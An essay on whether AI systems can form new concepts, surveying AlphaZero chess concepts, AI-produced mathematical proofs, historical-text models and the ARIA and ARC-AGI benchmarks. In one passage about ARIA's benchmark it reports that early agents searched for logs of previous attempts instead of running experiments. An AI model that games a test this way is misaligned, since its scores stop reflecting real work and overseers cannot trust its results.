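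Collins and Thorne's argument leaves room for AI scientists in principle. They explicitly allow that people may themselves be "meat machines", and they can imagine placing a language model in a community of gravitational-wave physicists, where it would pick up understanding from conversation the way Collins did over 45 years. The model would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, as Collins did. They count emails and text messages between colleagues who know each other as part of the same conversation, so a model with access to a group's messages would already be partly in that conversation.

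Their argument therefore applies to AI left outside such communities. It also separates proposing a concept from judging it, both of which the word "invention" can cover. Kepler could coin *vis motrix* alone, but other people had to decide whether it was worth keeping. In Sutton's terms, the community does much of the evaluation and retention, and it could do the same for a machine's proposals if its members were willing to take them seriously.

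### Which elements stay fixed?

Whether something counts as recombination or invention depends largely on which elements we hold fixed. Krenn and Champion describe Chef Watson, a 2013 IBM program that searched for new recipes. It scored a dish's novelty by how much the dish would change the overall pattern of known recipes, and used flavour data to estimate how pleasant it would taste. Chefs judged many of the results both novel and good, though all of them were combinations of ingredients on a list. The first person to make cheese added an ingredient to the list, but a chemist who starts from a list of atoms would count cheese as a recombination too.

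It is more useful to compare a new idea with the concepts the person could already use, and by that standard people sometimes do more than recombine. A child who learns to count can, for the first time, think about exactly seven things. *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2004) gives a historical parallel. "Number" once covered only the positive integers, and later came to include zero, fractions, negative numbers and irrational numbers such as pi. Under the old concept, 1 − 2 had no answer, however mathematicians combined the numbers they had.

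On this evidence, people reach new concepts through analogy, comparison and combining existing resources, rather than through a separate mental power of invention. They then use these concepts as single units in further combinations. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2023) makes this reuse central to its explanation of how people with limited mental capacity develop complex ideas, since they don't have to rediscover a concept each time they need it. A language model that arrives at a useful new concept during a conversation may have to rediscover it the next time, unless its harness saves the concept or developers later train the model on it.

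## Have AI systems produced new concepts or theories?

To show that a machine has a new concept, researchers need to know which concepts people already had. Chess suits this well because its experts have written down their ideas for centuries. AlphaZero learned the game without any of that writing, so it can't have copied its ideas from human examples. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, matched many human chess concepts to patterns that emerged in the program's network during training. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the same program for concepts that people lack, then tried to teach them to world champions.

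### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can learn from another and use to solve a task. When AlphaZero examines a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers, given by a list of weights, v. The weighted sum v · z measures how strongly the concept is present.

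The candidate concepts came from AlphaZero's search, which ends with a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. The researchers looked for weights, most of them zero, that score the preferred line higher than a rejected one at every step. Suppose a layer of the network produced only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) on the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) score the two lines 5 and 3, so whatever the second number represents may be the reason for the plan. The researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that the program had learned late in training.

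They then filtered the candidates twice. First, they tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each remaining v from patterns in grandmasters' games and from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%.

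Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts between them. Each attempted 12 or 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's best lines for them, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
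| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four champions' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a proof of concept, since the study had four participants and no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the champions may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

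One puzzle shows the kind of thing they were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra move looks pointless, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. Several moves later, White can sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

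Schut and colleagues say that the elements of this concept, provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, were already familiar to chess players, but that their use together was new. In Boden's terms, this is combination and exploration. They add that any description in words will make a concept sound familiar, because the words come from older ideas. AlphaZero evidently had useful knowledge that world champions lacked. It is harder to say whether that knowledge amounts to a new concept in a stronger sense, since nobody has managed to state exactly what it is.

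### The unit distance conjecture

Mathematics offers a clearer test because proofs are public, so anyone with the training can look for new ideas in them. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first time a language model settled a somewhat famous problem.

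Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each inner point has four neighbours at that distance, which gives about 2n pairs. If the grid is shrunk until a distance of 5 becomes 1, each inner point has 12 neighbours at that distance, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². This gives about 6n pairs. Distances whose squares can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give even more pairs. As n grows, the number of pairs from such grids eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n, but it stays below n^(1 + δ) for any fixed δ above zero. Erdős conjectured that this upper limit holds for every arrangement, but the model proved that some exceed it.

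Sums of two squares are tied to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. According to OpenAI's announcement, the model produced the new arrangements by replacing the Gaussian integers with larger number systems from algebraic number theory, which allow many more points at equal distances. Mathematicians had developed those systems for other purposes, and hardly anyone had thought of using them to make patterns of dots.

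The model therefore used existing tools to make a new connection. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports the same distinction from Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, who noted that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself. A mathematician who had found the same connection would have earned much praise for originality, so it would be odd to dismiss it as mere recombination when a machine finds it.

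### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was a much harder target. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs where it equals zero, which determine how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of them, apart from a known set that barely affects the distribution, have a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x is never off by much more than √x. Up to a trillion, for example, the estimate is 37,607,950,281 and the true count is 37,607,912,018. The difference of 38,263 is well below √x, which is a million.

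In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao explained why people valued the problem so highly. Williams reports that Tao was fairly sure solving it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas, so he was in effect predicting that a proof would show originality.

When Anthropic set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, the model did not prove it but raised the share of zeros known to obey it to at least 67.2%. Anthropic presented the result as an extension of mathematicians' existing ideas. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, and the number theorist James Maynard saw "no pathway" from such methods to the hypothesis itself. In October an OpenAI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement under which every zero has a real part below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved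 the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked that proof, unlike other recent ones by AI.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis and a generalisation of it. They released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four machine checks, including one with an independently written checker, found no errors. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

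The hypothesis is proved, but its proof is very hard to learn from. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short outline reads as if "written by an insane person", and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

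The neuroscientist Tony Zador examined whether the Riemann proof took new mathematics or a new connection. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he sorted its steps using a set of 35 existing fields and compared it with four other proofs in Lean, three of them found by people. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields, 12, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, 29%. Zador concludes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. He isn't a mathematician, and he used software to sort the steps, partly by file name. His map also has the same weakness as the patent codes, because it can only place a step in a field that already exists.

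Rubinstein's own guide to the proof, a 265-page draft written with the help of three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from one central inequality about powers of primes and two estimates that follow from published theorems. The guide reduces the central inequality to 13 further statements but does not prove it, and relies on the Lean code for the rest. If the proof contains a new concept, it is probably somewhere in that part. Williams thinks it is too early to say whether the proof has ideas that other areas of mathematics can use.

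It is also unclear how much of the originality was Claude's. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Persiflage, a mathematician, suggests in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that Alpöge's results reflect both his skill with AI and his access to better models and more computing power.

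Some philosophers think the lack of understanding matters more than any of this. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and gain insight from. That is a reasonable requirement, but it doesn't settle whether the proof contains a new concept. AlphaZero's chess ideas, for example, were in its network for years before anyone extracted them. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, similarly compares the result to AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which astonished the commentators and which players later studied for years.

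The proof weakens one sceptical reply to the earlier results, that the famous problems AI had solved happened to be easy for machines. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that people had named this problem in advance.

### VP ≠ VNP and the cheapest network

Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how hard certain quantities are to compute. For a 2 × 2 grid of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n grid, both are sums of n! products, which is more than two billion billion when n = 20. Because of the determinant's minus signs, subtracting one row from another leaves its value unchanged, so a computer can simplify a 20 × 20 grid first and finish with fewer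 than 3,000 multiplications. Mathematicians had suspected since the late 1970s that the permanent, which has no minus signs, has no comparable shortcut. The new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of n.

In his blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". But a proof can be important without containing a new concept. When two groups solve an old problem at almost the same time, the ideas they needed were often already available. That may have happened here, though the second group may also have known that a solution was close.

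The source of the ideas is stated much more clearly for another result from the same day. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects every town in a region, given the price of each possible cable. Computer scientists had long wanted a method of finding it whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible cables. By 1995 they had one that relied on random choices, and by 2000 they had one without random choices that was very slightly slower. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that reaches the desired speed without random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Khanna, Putterman and Song checked, simplified and clarified the work.

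This is stronger evidence of machine originality than the Riemann proof in one respect, because the people who credit the AI with the ideas understand them well enough to have simplified them. But their statement leaves open how far the ideas build on earlier algorithms.

### Zahavy's missing jump

All of these results are answers to questions people had already asked, in terms people had already defined. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argued in January 2026 that inventing a scientific theory is different and that language models can't do it. He relies on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans.

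- Deduction applies a rule to a case. All the beans in this bag are white and this handful came from the bag, so the handful is white.
- Induction infers a rule from cases and their results. Several handfuls from the bag were white, so all the beans in it probably are.
- Abduction explains a surprising result. There are white beans on the table beside the bag, so perhaps they came from it.

Zahavy believes language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. He uses "abduction" to mean both guessing a hidden cause and inventing a new rule.

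His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1907 Einstein realized that a man falling off a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, so they all seem to fall together, just as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, at least within a small region. He did not find the equations, R_ik − ½g_ik R = −κT_ik, until November 1915. The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had come very close in 1913, but they wrongly concluded that their candidate did not agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak.

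Zahavy stresses that Einstein was not trying to fix bad predictions. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. Its only known failure was that it left unexplained 43 arcseconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, less than a ten-millionth of the angle Mercury covers in that time. Astronomers attributed the discrepancy to an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. Physicists did not measure the bending of starlight by the sun, the most famous evidence for general relativity, until after Einstein had finished the theory. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and if it had detected the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, it might well have explained it with an extra planet, as astronomers did.

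Since the theory did not follow from the data, Zahavy concludes that induction could not have produced it. Deduction couldn't either, because it only draws conclusions from assumptions that someone supplies. He thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but not come up with those assumptions itself. Einstein arrived at them by imagining what a person in the box would feel, and a model trained on text has never felt anything. Zahavy proposes giving AI a world model in which it can act, for example by cutting the cable of a simulated lift and observing what happens.

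### How well does the argument hold up?

Zahavy is right that prediction error alone would not have led to general relativity. But physicists had another kind of error signal, because two of their best theories contradicted each other. According to Newton, if the sun suddenly moved, its pull on the Earth would change at once. According to Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, no influence can travel faster than light, which takes about eight minutes to get from the sun to the Earth. Zahavy concedes that an AI searching the scientific literature for inconsistencies could find such a conflict. He even classes the next step, proposing a field theory of gravity modelled on the existing theory of electromagnetism, as deduction.

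He replies that finding an error is different from finding the right correction, and history supports him. In 1912 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström began publishing a theory of gravity that obeyed special relativity without using Einstein's curved space and time. His theory removed the contradiction but was wrong. The contradiction showed where a new theory was necessary, but not which of several candidates was right.

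Data had little to do with starting Einstein's search, but prediction error later helped him choose among the candidate theories. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein knew by the summer of 1915 that his 1913 equations failed to explain Mercury's orbit, and he was thrilled that November when the new ones explained it correctly.

Newton's theory also left a coincidence unexplained. The mass that determines how strongly gravity pulls on an object is the same as the mass that determines how hard it is to accelerate, and experiments had confirmed this to one part in a billion. In Einstein's theory, the match follows from the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. A system that looked for simpler explanations as well as better predictions would have had a reason to investigate the match. Zahavy answers that reaching the simple theory took years of work on more complicated ones, so a system that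 always preferred simplicity would have given up. That is a good argument against a system that insists on improvement at every step, but AlphaZero's queen sacrifice shows that a learned system can accept a loss now for a gain later, at least when it has a reliable way of looking ahead.

The term "abduction" is also too broad for Zahavy's argument. A doctor who infers an infection from a rash is using known rules to guess a cause, as Peirce did with the beans, and language models do this routinely. Einstein invented a new rule, so Zahavy needs the narrower claim that models can't do that. He supports it with one historical case and an argument about bodily experience, but no experiment on any model. Einstein said that words played hardly any part in his thinking, but that doesn't rule out other ways of reaching the idea. Nobody had ever stood in a box accelerating through empty space, and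 the thought experiment is easy to describe in words.

The mathematical results of 2026 make it harder to treat proof as a mechanical process that begins after the creative work is done. To settle the unit distance conjecture, the model had to guess that number systems the problem doesn't mention would be useful, and that guess was itself a bold hypothesis. These results don't directly refute Zahavy, because he limited his proposal to the physical sciences.

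### The Einstein test

A test proposed by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, would be a more direct way to answer Zahavy. He would train a system on knowledge up to about 1911 and check whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) suggests a general version, in which an AI gets the information available before a known breakthrough and passes if it reproduces the breakthrough or something formally equivalent. A pass would mean more than a surprising proof by a modern model, because nobody could suspect that the answer was in the training data.

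Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 would have the idea in its training data. Such a model could only be tested on the long search for the equations of general relativity, which Zahavy already thinks a machine could manage. To test whether a model could come up with the idea of equivalence, the training data would have to stop before 1907.

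Michael Hla's experiment meets that condition. He trained a language model with 3.3 billion weights on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of the experiments that had led to modern physics. By his account, it sometimes responded with the right kind of idea, such as that light consists of definite amounts of energy or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, but it was too small to reason properly. The occasional successes are also hard to interpret. Someone who knew the later theories had chosen which experiments to describe, and much of the difficulty in 1900 was knowing which of thousands of observations mattered. A model that produces many vague statements will also produce a few that seem to a modern reader to anticipate later discoveries.

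Nick Levine, Alec Radford and David Duvenaud built talkie, a larger historical model with 13 billion weights, from English text published before 1931. That text is too recent to test whether a model could discover relativity, but researchers could use talkie to study later inventions. Levine and colleagues tested whether it could write Python, a programming language from the 1990s, from a few examples in the prompt. It managed only very simple programs. In one case, it turned a program that encodes a message by shifting the letters into a decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

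They also found that later information had leaked into the training data. An earlier version with 7 billion weights contained facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the larger one contained some details of the Second World War and its aftermath. Such leaks are hard to prevent, because digital libraries misdate some books and old books are often reprinted with modern introductions and footnotes. Leaks spoil any test of whether the model can make a discovery from the 1930s or 1940s, since a single stray paragraph might contain the answer.

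Even with clean data, a failure by models of this size would be weak evidence for Zahavy's claim. Suppose that developing a theory takes 20 consecutive correct steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete all 20 in about 1% of its attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time will do so in 82%. The weaker model could therefore fail almost every time without lacking any special faculty for invention. Researchers can partly correct for this by training an identical network on modern text, as Levine and colleagues did. If the modern model can't solve ordinary physics problems from 1900 either, the historical model's failure to invent relativity is unsurprising.

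The obvious solution is a larger model, but there may not be enough old text to train one. Levine and colleagues used about 260 billion tokens, whereas developers train leading models on many trillions. It may therefore be impossible to run the Einstein test in its pure form on models large enough to plausibly pass it.

### Invented laws of nature

Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a world's rules instead of withholding later knowledge from a model. A leading model can then use everything it has learned, and the answer still won't be in its training data. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, tried this with five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each had about five hidden rules that don't hold on Earth. ARIA has kept the details secret so they don't end up in future training data.

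ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (June 2026) describes the harness, Albert. After an initial exploration, one copy of the model proposes competing hypotheses and experiments to test them. A second copy picks the most useful hypothesis to test, and a third runs the experiment with three to six virtual instruments. The cycle repeats for up to 24 hours, until the second copy submits a theory. Each model had three attempts at each world, and ARIA counted the best one.

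| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All rules but one | All rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

If every world had exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found at most 16. All the models missed certain rules in ecology, genetics and physics. Scores had risen sharply over the preceding six months, and much stronger models have come out since June.

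In *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), a model lost no points for adding false rules to its theory but got no credit for a rule that was only partly right. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, so the researchers had to seal off each run. There are no scores from human scientists in the same worlds, which makes it difficult to judge how hard the rules the models missed were to find.

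ARIA set out to test the criticism that a model trained on existing text can only find simple variations on rules it has already seen. The results count against the strongest form of that claim, because GPT-5.5 found every rule in one of these worlds, even though ordinary scientific intuition could mislead a model there. The results are weaker evidence about whether models can form new concepts, because the designers decided what each instrument measures, so a model could describe its findings in terms they had supplied. By contrast, the pupils who learned to separate weight from density needed a quantity they had no word for. ARIA is not sure whether the common complaint that models can't invent new categories "stands up to scrutiny", and has asked other researchers to suggest experiments that could settle it.

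## How well do AI systems now learn an unfamiliar task?

ARIA had no human scores to compare its models with. The ARC-AGI tests are meant to compare how efficiently people and machines learn something new, so they come with results from hundreds of paid volunteers. François Chollet, a machine learning researcher, published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series.

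### Intelligence as efficient learning

Along with the first test, Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence, which ARC Prize gives as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". By this definition, playing chess well is a skill, and what matters is how much it took to acquire. AlphaZero needed 44 million games, so a person who becomes a decent player after 500 may be the more intelligent of the two. In outline, Chollet's formula is

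intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalisation) / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalisation is how far the solution is from anything the system has prepared for, so it is close to zero for a task the system trained on. Prior knowledge is anything the system starts with that helps with the task, including what its designers built in. Experience is the information the system takes in while learning.

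Suppose two systems become equally good at the same new game. Both start with 20 units of relevant knowledge, but the first needs 30 units of experience and the second needs 480. If each system's score is its skill divided by the sum of its starting knowledge and experience, the first scores ten times higher, because its total is 50 and the second's is 500. But if the first system's makers had already trained it on hundreds of similar games, it might have started with 470 units of knowledge. Its total would then also be 500, and the two scores would be equal.

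Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real person or program. The tests approximate the idea by making every task new and requiring only knowledge that nearly everyone has. The solver must count a little, recognise simple shapes and symmetries, and understand that objects persist and can block one another. Children usually have this knowledge by age four.

### The grid puzzles

The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 × 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get it right. Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same kind, with R for a red square, G for a grey one and a dot for an empty cell:

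| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · | · · · R |
| Example 2 | · R · · | · · · R |
| Example 3 | R · G · | · R G · |
| Test | R · · G · R · | ? |

The first example fits several rules, such as reversing the row or sliding the red square to the right-hand end. The second excludes reversal, which would have put the red square in the third cell. The third shows that a grey square stays where it is and blocks the red one. No example has two red squares, but the natural extension is that both slide, so the answer is · · R G · · R.

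*ARC-AGI-2* (2026), by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, describes how the second version of the benchmark combines several rules in one puzzle. In one example, the solver must cut out a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape.

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, using a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next four years, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score was only about 34%. Scores rose sharply in 2024, when systems began to adapt to each puzzle as they solved it. One team reached 53.5% by training its network further on each puzzle's examples. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000 per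 puzzle.

In May 2025, no AI system scored above 3% on ARC-AGI-2, whereas people succeeded in 75% of their attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, tested in November 2026, scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In ARC Prize's own competition, where entries must run offline, the winning score was 24% in 2025. This year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

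Some of this progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe a test that gave Google's Gemini 3 grids as plain numbers. Its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours. They concluded that its training data included a good deal of ARC material, but could not measure how much this helped. A developer could also have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check, which could produce millions of examples.

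But practice can't explain every success. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights, starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is given. It solved 20% of one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

### Games without instructions

Solvers of a grid puzzle can see all the relevant information at once, but players of ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, have to find it. The benchmark consists of 135 simple video games, none of which is explained to the player. AI systems are told little more than that they are playing a game and should win.

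Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action. The available actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. In the game cd82, the player has to discover that one key turns a container, that another applies paint, and that the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, describes how the designers tried to make the games new. They avoided words, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared games in pairs, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions joined together. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Only 25 games are public.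 The foundation tests commercial models on 55 others, the semi-private set, and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones.

To test whether people could solve the games, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt.

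When the test launched, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stated that "Humans score 100%". This meant that at least one person had solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 attempts (42%) completed every level.

### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions a system needs as well as how many levels it completes. If a is its number of actions on a level and h is the human baseline, the system's score for that level is

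S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels with baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. A system finishes the first four in 10, 25, 60 and 80 actions but never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.64, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so its score for the game is

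(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 27%

Beating the human baseline on one level can make up for a slower level but not for an unfinished one, because the game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In this example, the limit is 10/15, or 67%.

The forum user momom2 called the contrast between human and AI scores "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen a measure to produce the result it wanted. Squaring makes slow systems look worse, and people get 100% by definition. With help from Claude, momom2 roughly estimated that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

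That objection to "Humans score 100%" is fair, but squaring can't explain the first AI scores. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so any level it completes earns at least 4%. A total score of 0.5% therefore means that the levels a model finished made up no more than an eighth of the total weight.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

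In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games, with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. Much simpler programs had done better in a trial competition the previous summer, though on different games. The winner, with 12.58%, was a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen and tried those.

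ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why the next two models also failed. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The foundation used AI tools to compare 160 recordings of public games with the correct strategies, and a person checked the findings. The most common problem was that the models identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified after four moves that one key turned the container, and after six that another applied paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

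The models also mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong and other games from their training data, then wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as a version of Breakout. The agent that assumed Newton's mutual attraction in its invented universe had made the same kind of mistake.

Even completing a level could leave a model with a wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game, ka59, in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus 4.7 kept to its theory and never recovered. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often generated the right idea but moved on to others instead of acting on it.

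Scores began to rise in July, when GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in the foundation's standard harness. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in a harness that isn't named in the results list. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.95% in a harness that used OpenAI's own system for managing memory, and in November GPT-6.2 scored 100% in the same kind of harness.

### How much was memory?

GPT-5.6's low score puzzled OpenAI because its models were solving open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the score to the harness. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its recent moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped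 the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

If a model's reasoning isn't kept between moves, it may have to repeat it. For example, it might work out on its 40th move that a grey block undoes the last change, but write only "go left" in its notes, and then have to work out the block's purpose again on the 41st. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model condense old messages instead of losing them. With these changes, GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of the game cd82.

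An outside harness raised scores further without changing the models' weights. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. Two Claude models together reached 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 reached 95%. But the public games are easier, the researchers could study them in advance, and they reran games with low scores and kept the better result. The foundation had already found that gains from a harness may not carry over to other games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

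The foundation now reports two scores for each leading model, one for each harness. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Model, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
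| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives scores for six settings that control how much the model reasons. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, but all were at least 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, even with the reasoning setting at "none". Astra evidently did worse in the standard harness mainly because it could no longer look back on earlier information, not because it lacked thinking time.

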